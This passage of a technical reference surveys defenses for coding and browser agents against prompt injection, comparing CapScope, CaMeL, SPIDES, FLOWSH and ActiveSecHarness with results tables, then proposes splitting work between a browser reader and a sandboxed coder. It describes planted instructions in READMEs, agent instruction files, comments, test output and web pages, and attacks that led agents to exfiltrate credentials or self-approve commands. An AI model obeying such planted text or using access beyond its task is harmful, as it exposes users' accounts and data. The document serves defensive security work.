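Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python programs, each with one bug. They planted requests for plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's utilities. They put these requests in five places: a README, an instruction file for agents, a project-specific prompt file, a source comment and the output of the tests. They compared four sets of rules and ran each combination of program, location and rules three times, for a total of 300 runs. In every run, a main agent delegated work to three sub-agents that ran the tests, edited the code and checked the result. All the agents used Qwen3.5-Flash, an inexpensive model.

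| Rules | Attack carried out | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the planted requests involved nothing that looked dangerous. The shared policy applies least privilege to the task as a whole, and attacks still succeeded in 44% of runs. CapScope fixed as many bugs as the shared policy and reduced the attack success rate to 4%, so most of the gain seems to come from dividing the rights among the agents.

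The model was tricked into attempting the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness stopped all but three of those attempts. All three successes came through the instruction file, which the main agent normally reads. Since that agent also writes the subtasks and proposes the rights, the planted text may have influenced both. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can still succeed in this way or through a grant that is broader than its subtask requires.

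CapScope completed slightly fewer repairs than the setup without any rules, 68 against 72. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction left out a right that the repair needed. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests proposed the correct fix, but the work never reached the sub-agent that could make it. In the remaining three, the tests were passing but the run hit its 15-minute limit. The extra time is a more serious drawback, although much of it came from agents that kept retrying after a refusal, which a developer at the keyboard could have stopped.

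These are small repairs, and a large refactoring would be much harder to predict from a list of file names. CapScope also isn't meant to keep data secret. Agents can use search commands that read files outside their permitted folders, and a permitted test run executes whatever code the project contains. Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary for both reasons.

CapScope has no capability for a website. It could add a right for each origin, much like Google's Agent Origin Sets, but an agent could still misuse its access to the correct site. For example, an agent allowed to comment on a team's issues on a code-hosting site could paste a private log into a public issue. A narrower φ could name the repository and the kind of action, as Hossen's authority envelope names the account for a consent grant. But this requires a more detailed prediction before the task starts, and CapScope's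 predictions already missed something in two of 75 simple repairs.

Binding rights to objects matters because a name can point to different things at different times. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published attacks on coding agents to a check that approves a name, such as a file path, which a later step uses to reach a different object. For example, a developer might approve reading a harmless-looking file that is really a link to a password file. Commey's prototype identifies the object a request will reach, decides whether to allow access to that object, and checks again at the moment of use. Each approval covers only that object and works once. Of 74 scripted attacks, two succeeded against the prototype, both by disguising a secret in traffic to a permitted address. Against an ordinary list of allowed tools, 66 succeeded, and adding a command sandbox to that list reduced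 the number to 56. The prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Commey also found seven mistakes of this same kind in the prototype's own code while building it, which suggests that the principle is hard to follow in practice.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A capability check depends on who is making a request and what the request would do, but not on what led to it. With information-flow control, the harness instead labels data by its source, keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, and blocks actions that the labels don't permit. The main rule for agents is that untrusted data may not determine consequential actions.

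One way to follow the rule is the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, but it never sees untrusted text and refers to it only through placeholders. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. Suppose a developer asks an agent to send a colleague the total from an invoice, which is stored as placeholder 1. The privileged model asks the quarantined one to extract the total and store it as placeholder 2, then sends placeholder 2 to the colleague. Someone who tampers with the invoice can change the total but not who receives it.

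Google DeepMind's CaMeL added enforcement to this pattern. It takes the sequence of steps from the user's request, so retrieved data can't redirect them, and runs them in a special interpreter. It also attaches capabilities to each piece of data that define where the data may go, and checks them whenever the agent calls a tool. CaMeL's evaluation covered agents that handle email and web tasks, not coding agents.

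This approach needs tools with predictable effects, like "send an email to this address". A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and one click may open a menu while another deletes an account. A single page can also mix the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card.

### SPIDES

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends information-flow control to browser agents. Each piece of page content carries a label (I, R), where I is either trusted or untrusted and R is the set of parties who may read the content, such as the user and the shop. When the agent combines two pieces of content, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only parties in both reader sets may read it. For example, if the reader sets are {user, shop} and {user, bank}, only the user may read the result.

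The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the parts of each page. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. It assumes the user has accounts only on listed sites, so the unlisted ones hold nothing private.

The harness then hides any content that would make the agent's own label stricter and shows the model a placeholder. On a product page, the model sees the price, but placeholders replace the review and the card number. The model can have a quarantined model process the hidden text. It can also request the hidden text itself, but the harness then treats the agent's whole prompt as untrusted, or as private, for the rest of the session.

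Before each browser action, the harness checks two conditions. The first is that neither the prompt nor the action's arguments contain untrusted data. The second is that the destination may read everything the action could reveal:

o ∈ R_prompt ∩ R_arguments,

where o is the destination's origin. On a listed site, clicks, form submissions and page loads need the first condition, because they may use the authority of the user's account. On any other site, and for typing into a form without submitting it, either condition is enough. If no untrusted text has influenced the agent, SPIDES assumes that sending the data is what the user asked for. Reading a page is always allowed. When an action fails the check, the harness asks the user.

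Running code in a page is always blocked, because nobody can tell in advance what the code will do. This would get in the way of a developer with a broken tooltip, since the agent in Google's example looks for the conflict by running a script in the dashboard.

Zverev and colleagues built a benchmark called MicroNet to test the system. It has 28 linked websites with 470 pages, 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require the agent to carry information between origins. The attacks come from hostile websites, posts on trusted sites and embedded third-party content such as ads. In most attacks, once planted instructions reach the model, the test replaces the model's next actions with the attacker's, so those results don't depend on how well the model resists injection.

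The table combines the results that the paper gives separately for two groups of tasks and two groups of attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks successful, no defense | Attacks successful, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
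| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 0% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points with three of the models. Completion rose with the two Opus models as a side effect of hiding the text, which avoided some of the refusals by Anthropic's safety filters on tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages.

SOPGuard, a defense from Wang and colleagues that asks the user before data crosses between origins, let 53% to 73% of the attacks succeed. One attack was an instruction to copy a user's private recovery email into their public profile on the same social network. SOPGuard never intervened in 25 runs, because no data crossed between origins. SPIDES blocked all 25 because saving the profile was a consequential action and the agent had read untrusted text. Its reader sets didn't help, since the email and the profile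 belonged to the same site.

The 0% result also depends on who answers the approval requests. The test assumed an ideal user who refuses every request an attacker has influenced and approves the rest. SPIDES made about 1.8 requests per completed task. A real user would approve some of the attacks. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a dangerous command.

### Labels for shell commands

SPIDES decides about an action before it happens, which is harder for a shell command because a short command can start a program that opens hundreds of files. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Flowsh* by watching the command run. Several of them also worked on SPIDES, which uses similar labels.

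FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. The command's label starts as the label of the agent's prompt and becomes stricter with each input. File changes go into a temporary layer, and FLOWSH applies them only if the final label permits it or the user approves. It has to check network requests before they leave because it can't undo them. An agent that has read untrusted text can still edit the project, but it needs approval to change a file that will later run as code, such as a Git hook.

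The labels stay attached to files after the session ends. If a web page leads the agent to write a file today, a command that reads the file tomorrow is also untrusted. This addresses workspace poisoning, which the Rule of Two does not cover.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks that involve email, calendars and GitHub, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a standard test of command-line work. They ran each task three times. With an ideal approver, FLOWSH and the unrestricted sandbox both requested approval for every action they couldn't guarantee was safe. Without an approver, the unrestricted sandbox allowed every action, while FLOWSH blocked any action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

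| Measure | Unrestricted sandbox | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, ideal approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, ideal approver | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, no approver | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approver | 77.9% | 61.8% |
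| Attacks successful, no approver | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

FLOWSH removes most of the approval prompts that tire people out. In 39 of the 45 attack runs with an approver, its first request was about the attack itself, so the user hadn't already clicked through harmless ones. Kim and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the information in these requests helps people decide correctly.

The FLOWSH prototype ends every process that a command started. This caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench, because those tasks needed a server or virtual machine to keep running. A developer who wants the agent to start a local copy of a web application would have the same problem.

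### The objection that labels are too strict

Information-flow control is known for blocking ordinary work, usually because its labels only get stricter. Once an agent has read a stranger's bug report, it is untrusted from then on, even though the developer wants it to fix the bug. Hegelich and colleagues tested a crude version in which the harness forbids editing, running commands and internet access once the agent has read any outside text or sensitive file. It stopped all 12 scripted attacks but also blocked 10 of 12 ordinary workflows, all of which began with something like a bug report.

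Without an approver, FLOWSH completed all 18 office runs that used only trusted data and all six that mixed untrusted text with public data, but only six of the 27 that involved both untrusted text and private data. A signed-in browser almost always supplies both, so an unattended agent using one would probably do about as badly.

Kim and colleagues accept that their labels are sometimes stricter than necessary. If a command opens a private file and then makes an unrelated request, FLOWSH blocks the request as if it contained the file. Tracking data inside each program would be more exact, but it would need separate work for each programming language and could slow programs down. Instead, they let the user approve exceptions, which raised the share of office tasks completed from 58.8% to 88.2%. SPIDES takes a similar approach when the next step depends on what a page says. The agent asks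 to see the text, accepts the stricter label, and has the user approve what follows. On the 15 MicroNet tasks of this kind, the five models' completion rates ranged from 92% to 99%.

This works well for a developer at the keyboard. It helps less with agents that work unattended for hours, where the system has to refuse or someone has to relax the rules. It also relies on people to judge the remaining requests well.

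A further objection to SPIDES is that website operators have to label their pages. Zverev and colleagues reply that operators already supply similar information for accessibility, and that most elements can inherit a label from the section around them. But many sites do accessibility badly, and they may label their pages badly too. Mistakes would be dangerous, because SPIDES treats unmarked content on a listed site as trusted. If the operator of a code-hosting site never labelled its comments, a stranger's comment would count as the operator's own text. For now, the system seems more practical for a company's internal applications, where the same company can write the labels and the rules.

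Labels also do little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, SPIDES lets it press any button on a listed site and send private data anywhere. FLOWSH has the same exception by default. Kim and colleagues say that users can remove it to catch more accidents, but that this requires more approvals. A capability would limit this harm better, since an agent that misunderstands its task still can't open a site it has no right to. Capabilities and labels therefore cover different failures, and Bouras and colleagues suggest adding data-flow tracking to CapScope.

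### Shell and signed-in browser together

ActiveSecHarness, described in a November 2026 paper by Hegelich and colleagues, combines signed capabilities with data labels. Agents can narrow their capabilities but not widen them when they delegate. The labels show how trustworthy and how sensitive data is, and the system keeps a record of the labels on files that agents share. If one agent copies a secret into a notes file and another agent reads the file, the second agent can't send anything out. A policy that judged each action separately missed four of 12 scripted attacks, including one like this. The full system stopped all 12 and blocked none of the 12 ordinary workflows.

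This design avoids the crude lock's problem by relaxing the label after an agent summarizes outside text. The agent may then edit the project and run tests offline, but it still can't run arbitrary commands or use the internet. The relaxed label is a likely weak point because a summary could repeat the attacker's request.

The evidence for ActiveSecHarness is thinner than for SPIDES or FLOWSH. It comes mostly from tool calls the authors scripted, not from agents doing real tasks. The system first blocked 124 of 132 such attack calls, and it blocked all 132 only after the authors added five rules for cases it had missed.

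ActiveSecHarness checks files, archives, processes, network connections, credentials and shared files, but not the signed-in browser. CapScope covers files and commands, while SPIDES covers the browser but has no shell. FLOWSH comes closest, because reading an email or a GitHub issue through a connector tightens the limits on the agent's next command. But its tests used simulated email and GitHub services, which the agent reached through connectors instead of a browser with the user's logins. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests a defense on a desktop computer together with private copies of a forum, a chat service and GitLab, but it studies agents that operate a computer in general, not coding agents in a developer's own profile.

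Combining FLOWSH and SPIDES looks feasible, since FLOWSH accepts the label of the agent's prompt from the harness and SPIDES already maintains one. A command that the agent ran after reading a stranger's comment would then start out untrusted, a rule that all five products lack. The two systems would first need a common set of labels, because FLOWSH gives everything a command downloads from GitHub a single label, whereas SPIDES can distinguish the owner's settings from a stranger's comment on the same page.

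## A division of authority worked through one task

Until such a combined system exists, a developer can get some protection by splitting a job between two agents that each have half of the access. The division described below is this reference's own proposal. It joins parts that different groups have built or tested separately, but nobody has tested the combination.

### Five rules

Each rule responds to a failure in a published test or a released product.

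1. No single process holds both a shell and the developer's everyday browser profile. In the attack on Google's Antigravity, one agent took credentials from a project with its shell and sent them out with its browser.
2. The developer grants access for one task and one site, and withdraws it when the task ends. LayerX's puzzle page led agents into a GitHub account that the puzzle had no use for.
3. Text on a page may inform an agent's work but may not authorize an action. In Hossen's tests, a two-sentence note was enough to make agents give an outside program access to billing data.
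4. Commands and approvals must come through a channel that only the user controls. In the ThisBash attack, a browser extension sent the command and then approved it.
5. The service checks consequential requests itself. In Hossen's tests of the authority envelope, only the service's check stopped the agents' unauthorized requests.

The rule about page text is the hardest to enforce, because a model takes in everything it reads as one prompt. The other rules limit what happens when that one fails. If the process that reads a page has no shell, the page can't make it run a command, however persuasive the text is.

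### Separate identities and short-lived tokens

Official guidance supports much of this, although it is mostly about companies' own systems. *Back to the Future* (August 2026), a post from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person who operates them. It criticizes the usual setup on a developer's machine, where the agent runs under the local user account, because the agent then impersonates the user and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which of them did what. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also recommends that companies treat each agent as a distinct identity.

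A separate identity doesn't prevent misuse by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's rights. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work. A separate identity helps an investigator only if the agent's rights are narrow enough for an odd request to fail or stand out.

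Most websites have no way to register an agent, so the nearest substitute is a test account, an ordinary account that exists only for the agent. The company can give it fewer rights than the developer has and disable it without locking the developer out. The agent's actions also appear in the logs under its own name. If a whole team shares one test account, the logs no longer show which agent acted, and this is the kind of credential sharing that NIST warns against.

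When an agent calls a service directly instead of using its pages, a limited-scope token serves the same purpose. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "Identity & Privilege Abuse" among its top ten for agents because leaked credentials have let agents act far beyond their intended scope. According to the identity vendor Descope, OWASP recommends "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task". NIST says a token should work only at the service it is meant for, and points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a token carry a detailed permission instead of a broad role. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

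Short-lived tokens would limit the damage in the earlier example, where an agent creates a token for a command-line tool and leaves it in a settings file. A token that expires after an hour is little use to someone who finds it the next day. NIST lists configuration files among the places where unprotected tokens tend to end up.

Guidance on agent identity is unfinished. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The planned project concentrates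 on companies that control both the agents and the systems those agents use, so it largely excludes a developer's agent on another company's website.

### The staging dashboard, step by step

The developer uses two agents to fix the broken tooltip. The reader operates a browser but has no shell, and the coder edits files and runs commands but has no browser.

1. An administrator creates a test account that can view the staging dashboard and do nothing else.
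2. The developer starts the reader with a temporary browser profile, limits it to the dashboard and the address that supplies the chart data, and signs in with the test account.
3. The developer puts the coder in a container that holds a copy of the project, installs the packages the project needs, and then cuts the container's internet access except for the connection to the model.
4. At the terminal, the developer asks the reader why the tooltip is missing from one point on the chart. The reader moves the pointer over the point, inspects the page and fills in a fixed form.
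5. A short script checks the form and passes it to the coder, which finds the responsible source file, edits it and runs the tests.
6. The developer reads the change and puts it on staging, and the reader checks the point again.
7. The developer signs the test account out and closes the browser, which deletes the temporary profile.

Suppose the tooltip is on the page but another panel covers it. The reader enters that the tooltip exists but isn't visible, then gives the covering panel's name and the stacking order of each, say 10 for the tooltip and 40 for the panel. The form has no free-text field, and the script accepts a panel name only if it already appears in the project's source code, so a dashboard comment that recommends installing a package wouldn't fit in any field. Willison's dual-model pattern works on a similar principle, although his quarantined model has no tools and the reader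 can operate one site.

The container separates the coder from the reader. Without it, the coder could read the reader's browser profile from disk or connect to that browser through an open debugging port. The whole harness has to run inside the container because the built-in sandboxes cover only shell commands. NIST also suggests a tightly controlled container for agents that run on a user's own machine.

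The test account matters at least as much as the separate profile. If the developer signed in with their own company account, the new profile would also hold a session with the company's sign-in provider, which may open other company sites without a password. If eight of the 12 sites use that provider, a single agent with a shell would have 9 × 8 = 72 paths, even though the profile seems to be signed in to only one site. The address list should block the other seven sites, and with the test account, a mistake in the list exposes nothing more.

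A view-only account also blocks changes while still letting the reader hover, which the browser tools can't easily do. Google lets developers switch off groups of tools in Chrome DevTools for agents, including the input tools. Switching those off would prevent clicking and typing, but probably hovering too, since *Give your AI eyes* (Osmani, 2025), a post by a member of the Chrome team, lists it alongside them. The tooltip appears only on hover. With a view-only account, the reader can keep its input tools because the service rejects any change it tries to make.

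By default, Chrome DevTools for agents sends Google usage statistics and, when the agent records a performance trace, the URLs of the pages in it. The developer can turn off both for a private staging site. The default file access is already strict enough for the reader, because the file tools can use only the computer's temporary folder if the harness supplies no folders.

### Which paths remain

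The 13 contexts are now two, the dashboard and the computer, so the number of paths falls from 156 to 2 × 1 = 2.

| Kind of path | One agent, everyday profile | Reader and coder | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site to site | 132 | 0 | The reader is signed in to one site |
| Site to computer | 12 | 1 | The reader's form |
| Computer to site | 12 | 1 | The developer's update to staging, and a request to check again |
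| Total | 156 | 2 | |

The task needs both remaining paths, and both can still go wrong. Planted text on the dashboard could make the reader report a false cause, and the coder might then change the wrong file. The developer would probably notice, because the tooltip would still be missing.

The path back to the dashboard is more worrying because it carries code. If a hostile package or a planted instruction in the repository has influenced the coder, the coder's change will run in the browser of every colleague who opens staging. The proposal's only check on this is the developer's review. Reviewing one small change is easier than judging dozens of commands, but reviewers miss things too.

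The developer installs packages beforehand because downloading them while the coder works would make the package registry a third context and raise the number of paths to as many as 3 × 2 = 6. The count leaves out the model's provider, which receives the prompts of both agents. Many companies also fill their staging systems with copies of real customer records, so even a view-only account on those systems can read private data.

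### Changing a setting on a live site

Suppose the tooltip now works on staging but not on the live site, where an administrator's setting hides tooltips on large charts. The test account has no access to the live site. Only administrators can use the settings page, and the developer is one. Without administrator access, the agent can't do the task.

For a single setting, the developer should make the change by hand. The coder can find the setting's name and suggest the new value, and making the change then takes a minute. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would also rule out having an agent make the change.

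The choice is harder if the company has 40 customers, each with its own copy of the setting. People also make mistakes when they repeat a step 40 times. If the service offers tokens that can change only this setting, the agent still doesn't need the browser. The coder writes a script, and the developer reads it and runs it outside the coder's container with one of those tokens, set to expire within the hour.

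Many administration pages have no such token, and then the agent has to work in an administrator's session. Most of the rules still apply:

- The coder never touches that session.
- The agent that does gets a temporary profile signed in to the live site alone, and the developer signs it out afterwards.
- Before the agent opens the site, the developer writes down the 40 customers, the setting and its new value, and a program compares every request with that list. Hossen's suggested proxy check could do this, since a settings form often contains all the details.

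The program should check each request as the agent sends it. If a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision, according to the Australian Signals Directorate.

The developer approves the whole list once, at the terminal. Forty separate prompts would risk what NIST calls consent fatigue, and NIST mentions having users approve plans in advance as one way to reduce it. The company should also decide beforehand that changes to the live site need approval. According to CyberScoop, the joint guidance leaves that decision to the system's designers, not the agent.

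A good deal of risk remains. An agent signed in only to the live site has one context, and so no paths between contexts, but it could still delete a customer's account. The number of paths measures how far information can travel, not how much damage an agent can do in one place. An administrator's session can usually also export data, add other administrators and create tokens. The pages may contain text that customers wrote, and the service treats every click as the developer's.

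The agent can also simply choose the wrong customer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Hossen's test with two similar account names. If an agent picks the right customer 99.5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 40 changes is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%.

Checking requests against the list would catch a customer who isn't on it, but not a mistake the developer made in the list. It also works only for requests that pass through the program that does the checking. The developer can reduce the damage by trying one customer first and recording the old values, which would let them reverse a wrong setting but not a leak of customer data. Afterwards they should look for new administrators, tokens and webhooks, since those would outlast the session.

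### What the division costs

Setting this up takes time, and the split may also slow the agents down, as it did in CapScope's tests. Nobody has measured the setup time or the slowdown for this arrangement. If, for example, the test account, the container and the script took 90 minutes to prepare, and each task then took five minutes longer than with one agent, the added time would average eight minutes per task over 30 tasks. For a single tooltip it would be 95 minutes, which few developers would accept. The division therefore makes sense for a site that a team debugs often, and the team can share the container setup and the script.

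Some tasks will fail. A bug may appear only in the developer's own account, perhaps because that account has years of data or an unusual mix of permissions, while the page works in the test account. A half-finished checkout or a page that depends on an installed extension is just as hard to reproduce in a clean profile. The reader may also notice something strange that the form has no field for. It could then write a free-form description for the developer, who would decide what to tell the coder, though this is slower.

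Inconvenience is also a security problem, because people avoid inconvenient safeguards. Writing about consumer services, NIST says people will keep sharing their credentials with agents unless the secure path is also the easy one. The same is probably true of developers. Much ordinary debugging doesn't need this arrangement, since a fresh browser profile without logins is enough for a public page or an application running on the developer's own machine.

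### What is possible in December 2026

A developer with a cooperative administrator could set up most of the staging division now. The table lists which parts are available and who would have to provide the rest.

| Part of the division | December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary browser profile limited to listed addresses | Available; the list needs Chrome 149 or later | Nothing |
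| Coder with no browser and no internet access | Available | Nothing |
| View-only test account | Available if the company runs the service | Other services would have to offer accounts with narrow rights |
| Findings in a fixed form | Possible by hand or with the developer's own script | Harness vendors could build it in |
| Shell permissions that tighten after the agent reads a page | Research prototypes | Harness vendors would have to adopt them |
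| Approvals that web pages and extensions can't give | Depends on the product | Vendors that accept commands through a website would have to move approvals elsewhere |
| Tokens for one kind of change | Depends on the service | Services would have to support detailed permissions |
| Checks of a request against the user's task | Possible in a company's own applications | Services and harnesses would need a common way to pass on the task |

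A company that writes its own dashboard can build controls on the agent into the application, as well as supplying a test account. According to The Hacker News, Token's agent records every action, including blocked ones, and never sends a request that the platform has already refused. It can't save anything without the user's approval, and the application dims and locks while the agent is working, so the user can see when the agent is in control.

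Outside a company's own applications, progress depends on standards that are still drafts. WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft are writing, lets a website publish actions for agents to call and mark each one as read-only or consequential. Web Bot Auth, an IETF draft, lets an agent sign its requests so that a site can verify which agent sent them. According to the Hacker News article, a WebMCP action still runs with all the user's rights, Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the person the agent works for, and neither Chrome nor Edge describes a way to tell a website that an agent is controlling the browser. A site that adopted both drafts would still need another way to learn what the user had asked for.
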